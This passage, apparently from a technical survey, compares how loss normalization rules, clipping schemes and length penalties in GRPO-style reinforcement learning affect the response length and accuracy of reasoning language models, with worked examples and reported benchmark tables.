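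Fatemi and colleagues blame the KL penalty for a much more drastic shortening. When they ran GRPO on four unsolvable OlympiadBench problems, all the advantages were zero, and the model soon wrote responses of fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that short responses incur a smaller penalty. However, GRPO usually averages the penalty over a response's tokens, so a shorter response doesn't automatically incur a smaller one. The penalty is also lowest when the policy matches the base model, which writes thousands of tokens on hard problems. The penalty should therefore have pushed the policy back towards long responses, so the cause of the collapse remains unclear.

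## Other ways of averaging the loss

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues removed the length bias from GRPO by dividing every response's loss by the same constant. The same month, researchers at ByteDance and two universities published *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe that divides by the total number of tokens instead. Some later papers treat this token-level normalization as a fix for length bias, while others argue that it has its own length bias.

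### One group under three rules

In a group of $N$ responses, a token in response $i$ has one of these weights, depending on the rule:

$$\text{per-sequence: }\frac{1}{N|y_i|}\qquad\text{token-level: }\frac{1}{\sum_j|y_j|}\qquad\text{constant: }\frac{1}{NM}$$

$M$ is a fixed number, usually the token limit. The push on a token is its weight times the response's advantage. The table shows the weights, in ten-thousandths, for two right and two wrong answers when $M$ is 10,000.

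| Response | Tokens | Per-sequence | Token-level | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 0.25 |
| Right | 400 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 200 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 800 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 0.25 |
| Share of all weight on the 800-token answer | | 25% | 53% | 53% |

Per-sequence normalization gives a token in the short right answer a weight eight times as large in magnitude as that of a token in the long wrong one. The other two rules give these tokens weights of equal magnitude and opposite sign. The token-level weights are about 27 times the constant ones, but this factor is the same for all four responses, so the two updates differ only in size.

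Constant normalization and token-level normalization no longer agree once the batch contains a second prompt. Suppose the responses to a harder prompt are ten times as long, with 1,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. Under constant normalization, their tokens still have a weight of 0.25. If token-level normalization uses each group's own total, their weight is 0.67, a tenth of the weight of the easier prompt's tokens. Only constant normalization matches the gradient of the expected reward, which weights tokens from both prompts equally. Using the per-group total gives less weight to tokens from prompts with long responses, which are often the hard prompts where extra reasoning is most likely to help.

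A group's total token count includes the response being weighted, so a longer wrong answer still lowers the penalty on each of its tokens. If the 800-token wrong answer had run to 1,600 tokens, its token-level weight would have fallen from 6.7 to 4.3. This is a smaller drop than under per-sequence normalization, which would have halved the weight.

### Totals per group, per device and per batch

Dividing by the total number of tokens in the whole batch removes most of these differences. In the example with two prompts, every token then has a weight of 1/16,500, and one response has little influence on the total when a batch contains thousands of responses. Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) used this version in *ReSPO* because it made training more stable, and they note that it keeps the relative weights of the responses within each batch. Tokens still get less weight in a batch of long responses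 than in a batch of short ones.

Large training runs split each batch across several processors. If each processor divides by its own token count and the results are then averaged, a token's weight depends on which responses share its processor. Suppose one processor holds the 100- and 200-token responses from the table and another holds the 400- and 800-token ones. Each token on the first has a weight of 16.7, and each token on the second has a weight of 4.2. With one response per processor, this calculation is identical to per-sequence normalization, even if it is labeled a token average in the code.

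Papers do not always make clear which token total they mean. The formula in *DAPO* divides by the total for one group, while *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same method as dividing by the total for the batch.

### DAPO's case for token-level loss

*DAPO* argues that per-sequence normalization gives too little weight to the tokens of long responses. The policy is then slower to learn the reasoning in good long responses, and it gets too weak a penalty for the gibberish and repetition that the researchers often saw in very long ones.

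In "DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale", Yu et al. (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, on about 17,000 maths problems. With per-sequence normalization, mean response length rose more than they considered healthy, and so did entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. They report that training was more stable with token-level loss and that length increased in a healthier way. The length curves average over all responses, so they don't show whether wrong answers account for the difference.

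Token-level loss improved accuracy only slightly. The researchers started with ordinary GRPO, which scored 30 points on AIME 2024, and added their techniques one after another. A looser upper limit on probability increases and two changes to the treatment of overlong responses raised the score to 41. Token-level loss then raised it to 42, and replacing prompts on which all responses were right or all were wrong raised it to 50.

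The researchers added the techniques cumulatively, so the step from 41 to 42 measures what token-level loss adds to the ones before it. The earlier techniques may have already dealt with some of the same long, repetitive responses, so token-level loss might have gained more if they had added it first. One point on AIME is also only about a third of a problem, although they averaged over 32 attempts at each.

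### Two meanings of length bias

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balanced Aggregation* that token-level normalization introduces a bias related to response length, while *DAPO* uses it to control length. The disagreement comes partly from two different standards for what an unbiased loss should do.

One standard is that each response should count equally. Per-sequence normalization meets this standard because it gives every response in the table 25% of the weight. Token-level and constant normalization do not, because they give the longest response 53%.

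The other standard is that the gradient should match the gradient of the expected reward. This requires every token to have the same weight, which is true of constant normalization but not per-sequence normalization. Token-level normalization comes close when it divides by the total token count of a large batch. No rule can meet both standards when responses differ in length.

The second standard is the relevant one for explaining why responses grow. A loss that gives a long response more weight doesn't necessarily favour length, because the sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes that response more or less likely. In the table, the response with 53% of the weight is wrong, so the extra weight helps to make long failures rarer. If the long response had been right, the extra weight would have encouraged length, but maximising the expected reward would have done so too.

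Huang and colleagues object that token-level normalization ties the balance between right and wrong answers to their lengths. In the table, wrong answers have 67% of the token-level weight because they contain two thirds of the tokens. They are right, but the policy gradient has the same imbalance. The imbalance may still make training less stable, which would be a reason to limit it.

Per-sequence normalization can also make outputs either longer or shorter. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model whose outputs get longer as it reports more objects. Early in training, its shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, and per-sequence normalization gave their tokens larger updates. According to the paper's analysis, this pushed the model to report fewer objects, so the researchers switched to a constant divisor.

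### Noise grows with length

Even a gradient that is correct on average can be too noisy to train on. He and colleagues argue that a response's contribution to this noise grows in proportion to its length. If every token adds about the same variance $V$ to the gradient $g_i$ of response $i$, and the tokens' contributions are uncorrelated, then

$$\text{Var}(g_i)\approx V\,|y_i|$$

To check this, they sampled 128 responses to one maths question from Qwen2.5-7B and computed the gradient of each response. In the parameters they examined, a gradient's squared distance from the average gradient rose roughly in proportion to the response's length.

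They then compared the rules by relative noise, which is the standard deviation of the gradient divided by its size. For token-level and constant normalization it is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i|y_i|}}{N}$$

and for per-sequence normalization to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/|y_i|}}$$

For the four responses in the table, these come to 9.7 and 7.3, so per-sequence normalization has about a quarter less relative noise, although dividing by length distorts the update. The two values are equal when all responses have the same length.

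VL Norm, their own method, multiplies each response's gradient by

$$x_i=\frac{1}{M}\,\frac{|y_i|^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j|y_j|^{-\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0$, this is constant normalization. With $\alpha=1$, it has the lowest possible variance under their assumptions. The weights in a group always add up to $1/M$, and He and colleagues conclude that the method is unbiased for any $\alpha$.

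That conclusion holds only if the lengths are fixed numbers, unrelated to the gradients they multiply. But length is a property of the sampled response, and long and short responses push the policy in different directions. With $\alpha=1$, VL Norm gives the responses in the table's group exactly the same relative weights as per-sequence normalization, so the bias within the group remains. It changes only how much weight each group gets, which stops groups with long responses from having smaller updates overall.

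The researchers tested the rules on maths problems and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They used Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters and a limit of 3,072 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | CountDown, 3B | CountDown, 7B | Maths, 3B | Maths, 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sequence | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 | 68.0 |
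| Token-level | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 | 67.2 |
| Constant | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 | 66.2 |
| Constant, advantages not divided by the standard deviation | 75.5 | 80.9 | 50.6 | 57.9 | 66.2 |
| VL Norm, $\alpha=1$ | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 | 69.1 |

On maths, the first four rows are within a point of each other. The differences are larger on CountDown, where responses often ran past the token limit. He and colleagues think these responses dominated the gradient when every token had equal weight. Training with token-level or constant normalization also tended to produce sudden jumps in entropy, often followed by drops in accuracy. The scores come from the best saved version of each model, chosen using the test problems, so small differences mean little.

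In Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues both switched the loss to a constant divisor and removed the division by the standard deviation. The two rows for constant normalization show the effect of the second change when the loss already uses a constant divisor. Average accuracy stayed the same, but the table doesn't report the effect on length.

VL Norm's advantage over per-sequence normalization must come from the balance between groups or between stages of training, because both methods give the responses within a group the same relative weights. With VL Norm, the 7B model's maths responses suddenly lengthened at around 300 and 400 steps, and accuracy rose at the same points. This growth seems to have been useful, and down-weighting long responses evidently did not prevent it.

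### Which rule trains better models

Huang and colleagues proposed balanced aggregation as a compromise between the rules. It averages the loss over all tokens of the right answers, does the same for the wrong answers, and weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. In the example with lengths of 100, 400, 200 and 800, every token in a right answer has a weight of 10 ten-thousandths and every token in a wrong answer has a weight of 5 ten-thousandths. Tokens in the long wrong answer are therefore no longer penalized less than tokens in the short one. However, if both wrong answers doubled in length, each of their tokens would count half as much, so lengthening the wrong answers as a set can still dilute the penalty per token.

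They compared the three rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and Qwen3-1.7B, with a limit of 8,192, keeping the rest of the training recipe unchanged. Each cell gives the highest accuracy during training and the accuracy after the last step, averaged over six maths and coding benchmarks.

| Training problems and model | Per-sequence | Token-level | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8%, 34.5% | 36.0%, 33.6% | 36.3%, 34.2% |
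| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5%, 44.8% | 48.8%, 43.6% | 49.3%, 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1%, 31.7% | 35.4%, 32.9% | 34.2%, 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1%, 46.1% | 48.4%, 43.5% | 48.8%, 46.4% |

Token-level normalization had higher peak accuracy than per-sequence normalization in three of the four comparisons, but lower final accuracy in three. Balanced aggregation had the best final accuracy in three. Huang and colleagues suggest that token-level normalization does better when response lengths vary a lot, because per-sequence normalization then gives long responses very little weight. They suggest it does worse when right and wrong answers differ greatly in length.

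The starting model may also matter. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), token-level loss trained the base version of Qwen3-8B faster and to higher accuracy, especially on hard problems. Per-sequence normalization did better on most datasets with the version already trained to follow instructions and reason. The paper's explanation is that such a model already reasons reliably, so giving every token equal weight is unnecessary or even harmful. Alternatively, this model's responses may have been longer and more varied, which would make the extra noise a bigger problem.

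*λ-GRPO* (2025) combines all three rules in one formula with a parameter $\lambda$, which the program adjusts during training, so no rule has to be chosen in advance. Positive values give long responses more weight, negative values give short ones more, and zero is neutral. The paper reports consistent improvements on maths benchmarks. But because training can adjust $\lambda$ to favour long responses, it may itself cause length growth, so it is worth tracking alongside response length.

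### Ratios for whole responses

GRPO computes and clips a separate probability ratio for each token. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that these ratios are noisy and that the noise builds up over long responses. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. In one such model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the experts active for a given response changed after each update.

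Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response. The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without it, $s_i$ would be their product, and small changes would compound with length. If every token became 0.1% more likely, the product would be 1.1 for a response of 100 tokens, 2.7 for one of 1,000 and about 22,000 for one of 10,000. With the exponent, $s_i$ is 1.001 in all three cases, so the same clipping range can be used for every length.

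GSPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\Big(s_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Big)$$

Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's two clipping limits to 0.0003 and 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. With GSPO's limits, if a response has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.001, none of its tokens contribute to the update. GSPO clipped roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO in their experiments, but it trained more efficiently and remained stable on mixture-of-experts models.

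Leaving clipping aside, the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_iA_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The factor $1/|y_i|$ remains, here because of the exponent in the ratio. All tokens within a response now have the same weight, but that weight is still smaller in longer responses.

The exponent also makes GSPO correct less for a given change in a response's probability when the response is longer. To estimate the gradient of the current policy's expected reward, each response's gradient should be multiplied by the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Chen and colleagues call this ratio $W$. Suppose a response has become 100 times less likely since it was sampled, so that $W$ is 0.01. GSPO's ratio is then 0.955 if the response has 100 tokens and 0.995 if it has 1,000.

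Using $W$ directly would make training very noisy, so Chen and colleagues replace it with a smooth function that depends on the sign of the advantage. For right answers with a positive advantage, the weight is

$$\frac{1+W}{2}\,e^{1-W}$$

which is 1 when the policy hasn't changed and about 1.36 when $W$ is 0.01. This matters for length because small changes add up over many tokens, so long responses tend to end up with a very low $W$. The function keeps the signal from long right answers even when the policy has become unlikely to write them. For wrong answers, a different function reduces the weight towards zero when $W$ is very low or very high.

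The advantage over other methods appeared mainly when each batch of responses was used for many updates. With 8 updates per batch, average accuracy was about the same as with the best alternative. With 16, it was 0.8 points higher for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 3.2 points higher for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. With 32, it was 1.3 and 1.9 points higher, respectively. Responses also grew faster early in training, especially with 32 updates. Chen and colleagues attribute the early gains to learning from long correct answers.

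### Why responses got shorter under GSPO

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* compares GRPO and GSPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. The training runs differed only in the loss. Response length increased under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO.

Both losses contain the factor $1/|y_i|$, which favours short right answers and long wrong ones. According to the paper, clipping upsets the balance between these effects. GSPO drops a right answer once its ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ and a wrong answer once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. In practice, developers set the lower limit closer to 1, so GSPO drops more wrong answers than right ones, and the preference for short right answers dominates.

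A separate experiment fits the idea that clipping sets GSPO apart. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that GSPO's training curves hardly changed when the researchers stopped multiplying the gradient by $s_i$ but kept the clipping. Since $s_i$ stays close to 1, it has little effect on the weights. Neither paper directly tested the explanation by checking whether equal clipping limits would prevent the shortening.

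The proposed correction, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term in the objective by its length:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|y_i|\,\min\Big(s_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Big)$$

In the gradient, $|y_i|$ cancels $1/|y_i|$, so every unclipped token has the weight $s_iA_i/N$. This is constant normalization, apart from the ratio and the clipping. Multiplying by length increases the total penalty for a long wrong answer as well as the total reward for a long correct one, so it doesn't simply reward writing more.

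The researchers trained three models with both losses. Accuracy is an average over four maths benchmarks for the first model, two for the second and six visual reasoning benchmarks for the third.

| Model | GSPO accuracy | LUSPO accuracy | GSPO mean tokens | LUSPO mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 37.3% | 41.3% | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 68.0% | 80.0% | 6,757 | 11,014 |
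| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 43.6% | 45.6% | – | – |

The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 30-billion-parameter model went from 59.2% to 76.3%. The vision model did better with LUSPO on average but lost 1.3 points on DynaMath, one of the six benchmarks. GRPO, at 44.0%, was slightly ahead of GSPO and behind LUSPO.

The longer responses are good evidence that the factor $1/|y_i|$ had been holding length down, since LUSPO changes nothing else in the loss. It is less clear that the extra length caused the gains in accuracy, because LUSPO also gives long responses more weight in training, which could improve the model's reasoning even if response length stayed the same.

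The training data mattered as much as the loss in determining whether responses grew or shrank. The vision model's response length had collapsed when it trained with GSPO on ViRL39K, a set of science and general reasoning questions with images. Responses grew under the same loss when the researchers added DAPO-Math-17k, the maths problems from *DAPO*, with a blank image attached to each so that the vision model could use them. The researchers attribute this growth to the maths problems needing more complex reasoning, which made longer responses more likely to earn the reward.

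GSPO's average accuracy was 43.6% on both sets of training data, although its responses got shorter on one and longer on the other. LUSPO averaged 45.9% on the combined data and again produced longer responses than GSPO. So responses can still grow under a loss that favours short correct answers if longer reasoning helps solve the training problems. That growth doesn't guarantee better results on other tests.

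## Length penalties in the reward

Developers who want shorter responses can add a length penalty to the reward. The form of the penalty determines which responses get shorter and how much accuracy the model loses.

### Responses that reach the token limit

Even without a length penalty, long responses can lose reward, because training programs usually score a truncated response as a failure. *DAPO* argues that this makes the reward noisy, because sound reasoning can lose reward just for being long. Suppose two responses follow the same correct reasoning, but one needs 20,000 tokens to reach the answer and the other needs 21,000. *DAPO* gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so with a limit of 20,480 tokens the first response scores 1 and the second −1. Training then encourages the reasoning in the first response and discourages the same reasoning in the second.

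The first remedy, overlong filtering, leaves truncated responses out of the loss. Adding it to ordinary GRPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36% and made training more stable.

Filtering out truncated responses also removes a pressure against length. In an invented group, two right answers have 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, a wrong answer has 5,000, and a truncated response has 20,480. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If every token has the same weight, the sum of advantage times length is −11,480, so the update pushes the model toward shorter responses. Leaving out the truncated response changes the sum to +9,000, which pushes the model toward longer ones. The model also gets no penalty for responses that loop until they are truncated.

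Many truncated responses would probably have been wrong even if they had been allowed to finish. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that longer responses were more often wrong on six maths benchmarks, even when they ended well below the 32,000-token limit. Filtering out truncated responses therefore probably discards some accurate penalties along with the noisy ones.

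*DAPO*'s second remedy, soft overlong punishment, replaces the sudden drop at the limit with a gradual one:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{zone}}\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{zone}})-|y|}{L_{\text{zone}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{zone}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[2pt] -1 & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

The limit $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens, and the penalty zone $L_{\text{zone}}$ covers the last 4,096. A response of up to 16,384 tokens receives no penalty, one of 18,432 tokens receives a penalty of 0.5, and one of 20,480 receives a penalty of 1. The program subtracts the penalty from the correctness score, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. At 18,432 tokens, a right answer therefore scores 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. A right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, whatever their lengths, because the penalty never exceeds 1 and the correctness scores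 differ by 2.

Soft overlong punishment raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. Together, the two remedies account for nine of the 20 percentage points between ordinary GRPO and the full recipe, although the researchers measured each change with the earlier ones already in place.

With this penalty, a truncated response scores lower than a wrong answer that ends early. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise scores a wrong answer 0 and an overlong response −1. If a group contains no right answers, the wrong answers that ended in time then get positive advantages, so the model learns to finish within the limit but not to answer correctly. *DAPO*'s full recipe avoids this by replacing prompts on which every response is wrong.

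### Deciding what counts as long

Soft overlong punishment only affects responses near the limit. A penalty that shortens responses in general needs some standard of comparison, and the simplest is a fixed scale. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses

$$\text{penalty}=\alpha\,\frac{|y|}{L_{\max}}$$

to discourage correct answers from being too long. Every token costs the same on every prompt, so the model has most to gain from shortening its answers to problems that need long reasoning.

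Other methods compare a response with other responses to the same prompt. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer 0 and a right answer

$$1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y|-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and the program calculates the mean and standard deviation from the correct responses to that prompt. This is the method that Nohara and colleagues tested as RLOO-LP. An answer of average length loses half of $\alpha$, whether the average is 500 tokens or 10,000. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the same period, also put a length penalty in the reward. Arora and Zanette describe it as similar in principle to theirs, though not identical.

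A third approach makes the penalty depend on difficulty. The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) uses the share of correct responses to the prompt, $\text{acc}(x)$:

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\beta\,|y|\,\max\!\left(\text{acc}(x),\tfrac1N\right)$$

With 16 responses per prompt, a token costs 16 times as much on a prompt that the model always solves as on one that it solves once or never. The Powered Length Penalty of Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, estimates difficulty from the length itself. A wrong answer scores 0 and a right answer scores

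$$1+\frac{\alpha}{|y|^{\gamma}}$$

The bonus falls quickly at short lengths and then flattens out, so long answers differ little in reward.

The next table shows how much reward a correct answer gains under each formula when its length is halved. In this invented example, the model always solves the easy prompt and solves the hard one a quarter of the time. For Arora and Zanette's formula, the longer answer is one standard deviation above the mean length and the shorter one is one standard deviation below.

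| Penalty | Settings | Easy prompt, 600 to 300 tokens | Hard prompt, 12,000 to 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | $\alpha=0.5$, $L_{\max}=16{,}000$ | +0.009 | +0.188 |
| Arora and Zanette | $\alpha=0.2$ | +0.092 | +0.092 |
| Adaptive Length Penalty | $\beta=0.5/16{,}000$ | +0.009 | +0.047 |
| Powered Length Penalty | $\alpha=4$, $\gamma=0.5$ | +0.068 | +0.015 |

The fixed scale pushes for short answers most strongly on the hard prompt. ALP reduces that pressure to a quarter, but it still rewards the cut on the hard prompt more than the one on the easy prompt, because the cut removes many more tokens from the hard answer. Only the Powered Length Penalty rewards the cut on the easy prompt more, but it treats a padded 12,000-token answer to an easy question as leniently as a necessary 12,000-token answer to a hard one.

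### What the penalties achieved

A strict version of the fixed scale gives no reward above a set length. In *HMPO*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3.5-9B, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer of fewer than 12,000 tokens and 0 for everything else. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 82.8% to 82.1%, and responses became 12.4% shorter, from about 23,100 tokens to 20,200. The shortening stalled because many responses were already below 12,000 tokens, where cutting more tokens did not increase the reward.

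Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for only 100 steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, responses became about 50% shorter with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, they became 30% shorter and accuracy fell by one point. On AIME 2024, they became 16% shorter and accuracy rose slightly. Responses shortened most on the easiest problems, even though the formula treats all prompts alike, probably because the model's answers to those problems contained more unnecessary text.

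ALP's clearest success was with Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored about five points higher on AIME 2024 than it did without a penalty and used about half as many tokens. Nohara and colleagues point out that the best penalty strength varied across models and methods, so developers still have to search for it.

Ling and colleagues compared the Powered Length Penalty with Arora and Zanette's formula. They trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K alone, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, and averaged three training runs for each setting. They also tested the untrained models with a prompt that asked for as little output as possible. The table gives accuracy and mean tokens.

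| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 76.5%, 720 | 82.9%, 5,446 | 27.7%, 15,643 |
| 1.5B | Request for brevity | 75.1%, 738 | 83.1%, 5,054 | 33.3%, 15,892 |
| 1.5B | Arora and Zanette | 85.4%, 702 | 83.2%, 3,641 | 33.3%, 15,087 |
| 1.5B | Powered Length Penalty | 86.3%, 411 | 85.1%, 3,606 | 33.7%, 13,327 |
| 7B | None | 92.6%, 1,629 | 92.4%, 4,141 | 54.7%, 12,816 |
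| 7B | Request for brevity | 87.7%, 619 | 91.4%, 3,614 | 49.7%, 13,783 |
| 7B | Arora and Zanette | 89.2%, 226 | 90.7%, 2,329 | 48.7%, 9,721 |
| 7B | Powered Length Penalty | 90.1%, 218 | 91.3%, 1,906 | 55.7%, 9,056 |

With the 7B model, Arora and Zanette's formula lowered AIME accuracy by six points, while the Powered Length Penalty saved more tokens without lowering it. Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to their penalty's weaker pressure on long answers. I would not rely on the AIME results, though. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the request for brevity changed accuracy by about five points in each direction while making the answers slightly longer. Training only on grade-school problems may also have contributed to the drop, since Arora and Zanette's own model kept its AIME accuracy.

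The GSM8K results are more reliable because the test has 1,319 questions. The 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on it while using 87% fewer tokens.

### Multiplying and adding

The HMPO method of Zheng and colleagues sets a separate length budget for each prompt, equal to the median length $b$ of the correct responses in the group. The reward is a product,

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}\cdot R_{\text{token}},\qquad R_{\text{token}}=\min\!\left(1,\ \cos\frac{\pi |y|}{2b}+\lambda\right)\ \text{if } |y|<b$$

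where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{token}}$ is 0 for wrong answers and for any response of length $b$ or more. The researchers compared this product with the sum $R_{\text{acc}}+R_{\text{token}}$.

The next table shows the advantages for an invented group of six responses. The median length of the right answers is 7,500 tokens, and $\lambda$ is 0.8, as in the paper. The last column shows a simpler additive penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens on every response, right or wrong.

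| Answer | Tokens | Product | Sum | Per-token penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,000 | +1.41 | +1.22 | +1.06 |
| Right | 6,000 | +1.41 | +1.22 | +0.84 |
| Right | 9,000 | −0.71 | 0 | +0.51 |
| Right | 12,000 | −0.71 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.71 | −1.22 | −0.81 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −0.71 | −1.22 | −1.79 |

The per-token penalty reduces the reward less for a short wrong answer than for a long one. The product and the sum both give wrong answers the same reward regardless of length, so neither gives the model an incentive to keep them short.

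The product gives the two long right answers the same negative advantage as the wrong ones, so Zheng and colleagues' description of it as putting correctness first and length second is only partly true. If only one response in a group is right, its length is also the median, so by the formula it scores 0 and the group provides no training signal. Such groups often come from the hard prompts that the model has most to learn from.

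With $\lambda=0.8$, the reward stays at 1 up to about 87% of the median, declines to 0.8, and then drops to 0 at the median, although the paper calls the cosine a "soft landing".

The product still did slightly better in practice. On Qwen3.5-9B, it gave 82.8% accuracy with 46.0% fewer tokens, while the sum gave 80.8% with 41.7% fewer. The difference may be due to chance, since accuracy varied just as much across other settings of $\lambda$, with no clear trend (79.8% at 0.4 and 81.2% at 1.0). The two forms also had similar accuracy curves during training.

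### How normalization inflates a small penalty

A penalty that looks negligible next to the reward for a right answer can become just as strong once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group consists of two correct responses that score 0.99 and 0.97 after a small length penalty. The mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation 0.01, so the advantages are

$$\frac{0.99-0.98}{0.01}=+1,\qquad \frac{0.97-0.98}{0.01}=-1$$

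The shorter and longer correct responses get the same advantages as a right answer scored 1 and a wrong answer scored 0, so training discourages the longer correct response as strongly as it would discourage a wrong one.

The penalty's effect depends on the other responses in the group. If a wrong answer with a score of 0 is added, the three advantages are +0.73, +0.69 and −1.41, so the penalty barely separates the two correct responses. Length determines the advantages only when all the responses are equally correct, which becomes common on easy prompts as training progresses. Without a penalty, such groups would contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

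If every response in a group is correct and the reward is $1-\lambda \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$ on any fixed scale, then

$$A_i=-\frac{\ell_i-\text{mean}(\ell)}{\text{std}(\ell)}$$

The strength $\lambda$ no longer appears, so lowering it doesn't weaken the penalty in these groups. Two correct answers of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens get the same advantages as two of 1,000 and 10,000. Normalization would also undo the main feature of the Powered Length Penalty, since correct answers of 7,000 and 10,000 tokens would get advantages of plus and minus one, just like correct answers of 300 and 600.

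Ling and colleagues avoid this, as do Arora and Zanette, by calculating each response's advantage as its reward minus the mean reward of the other responses, without dividing by the standard deviation. The two correct responses in the first example would then have advantages of +0.02 and −0.02. Dr. GRPO also leaves out this division, so it should keep a small penalty small too.

### Short wrong answers

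Inflation is most harmful when a penalty also applies to wrong answers. ALP penalizes every token even if no response to the prompt is right, because the factor $\max(\text{acc}(x),1/N)$ never reaches zero. Suppose four wrong answers have 500, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. After GRPO's normalization, their advantages are +1.49, +0.23, −0.50 and −1.22 for any positive $\beta$. The 500-token wrong answer gets a larger advantage than a right answer gets in a group where half the answers are right. The model can learn to give up quickly on the problems it finds hardest, unless the training recipe discards groups with no right answers, as *DAPO* does.

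Thinkless, which trains a model to choose between a short mode and a thinking mode, had the most extreme collapse into short wrong answers in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. In their reproduction with Qwen3.5-9B, the model settled almost entirely on the short mode within ten steps. The average response shrank from 23,065 tokens to 711, and accuracy fell from 82.8% to 10.5%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the imitation training that comes before reinforcement learning in this method, which had already damaged the model's reasoning. The case therefore isn't clean evidence about length penalties, but it does show that reinforcement learning may fail to restore long reasoning once a model has stopped using it.

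### Lost accuracy on hard problems

If wrong answers earn no credit for brevity, a model gains nothing by shortening them, but its accuracy can still fall. Arora and Zanette chose their formula so that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. They analyse a highly simplified setting in which the model can give any response any probability and can produce a right answer to every prompt. In that setting, a model that maximizes their reward answers every prompt correctly and briefly.

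A real model has to choose how to reason before it knows whether the answer will be right. Suppose that a long approach to a problem succeeds 90% of the time and a short one 85% of the time, and that their lengths are one standard deviation above and below the mean. With $\alpha=0.2$, the expected rewards are

$$0.90\times(1-0.2\times0.73)=0.77,\qquad 0.85\times(1-0.2\times0.27)=0.80$$

The model receives a higher average reward with the short, less accurate approach, even though a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one. This would be true as long as the short approach succeeded more than about 81% of the time.

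HMPO's training curves show such a trade-off. Zheng and colleagues trained on 6,500 difficult maths problems, and responses shortened steadily. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 85.2% before training and 84.6% at step 16, but it dropped sharply after step 20, when the model had begun to leave out necessary reasoning. The median budget makes this hard to avoid because about half of the correct answers are always at or above the median length, however short they have become, so the pressure to shorten never ends on its own.

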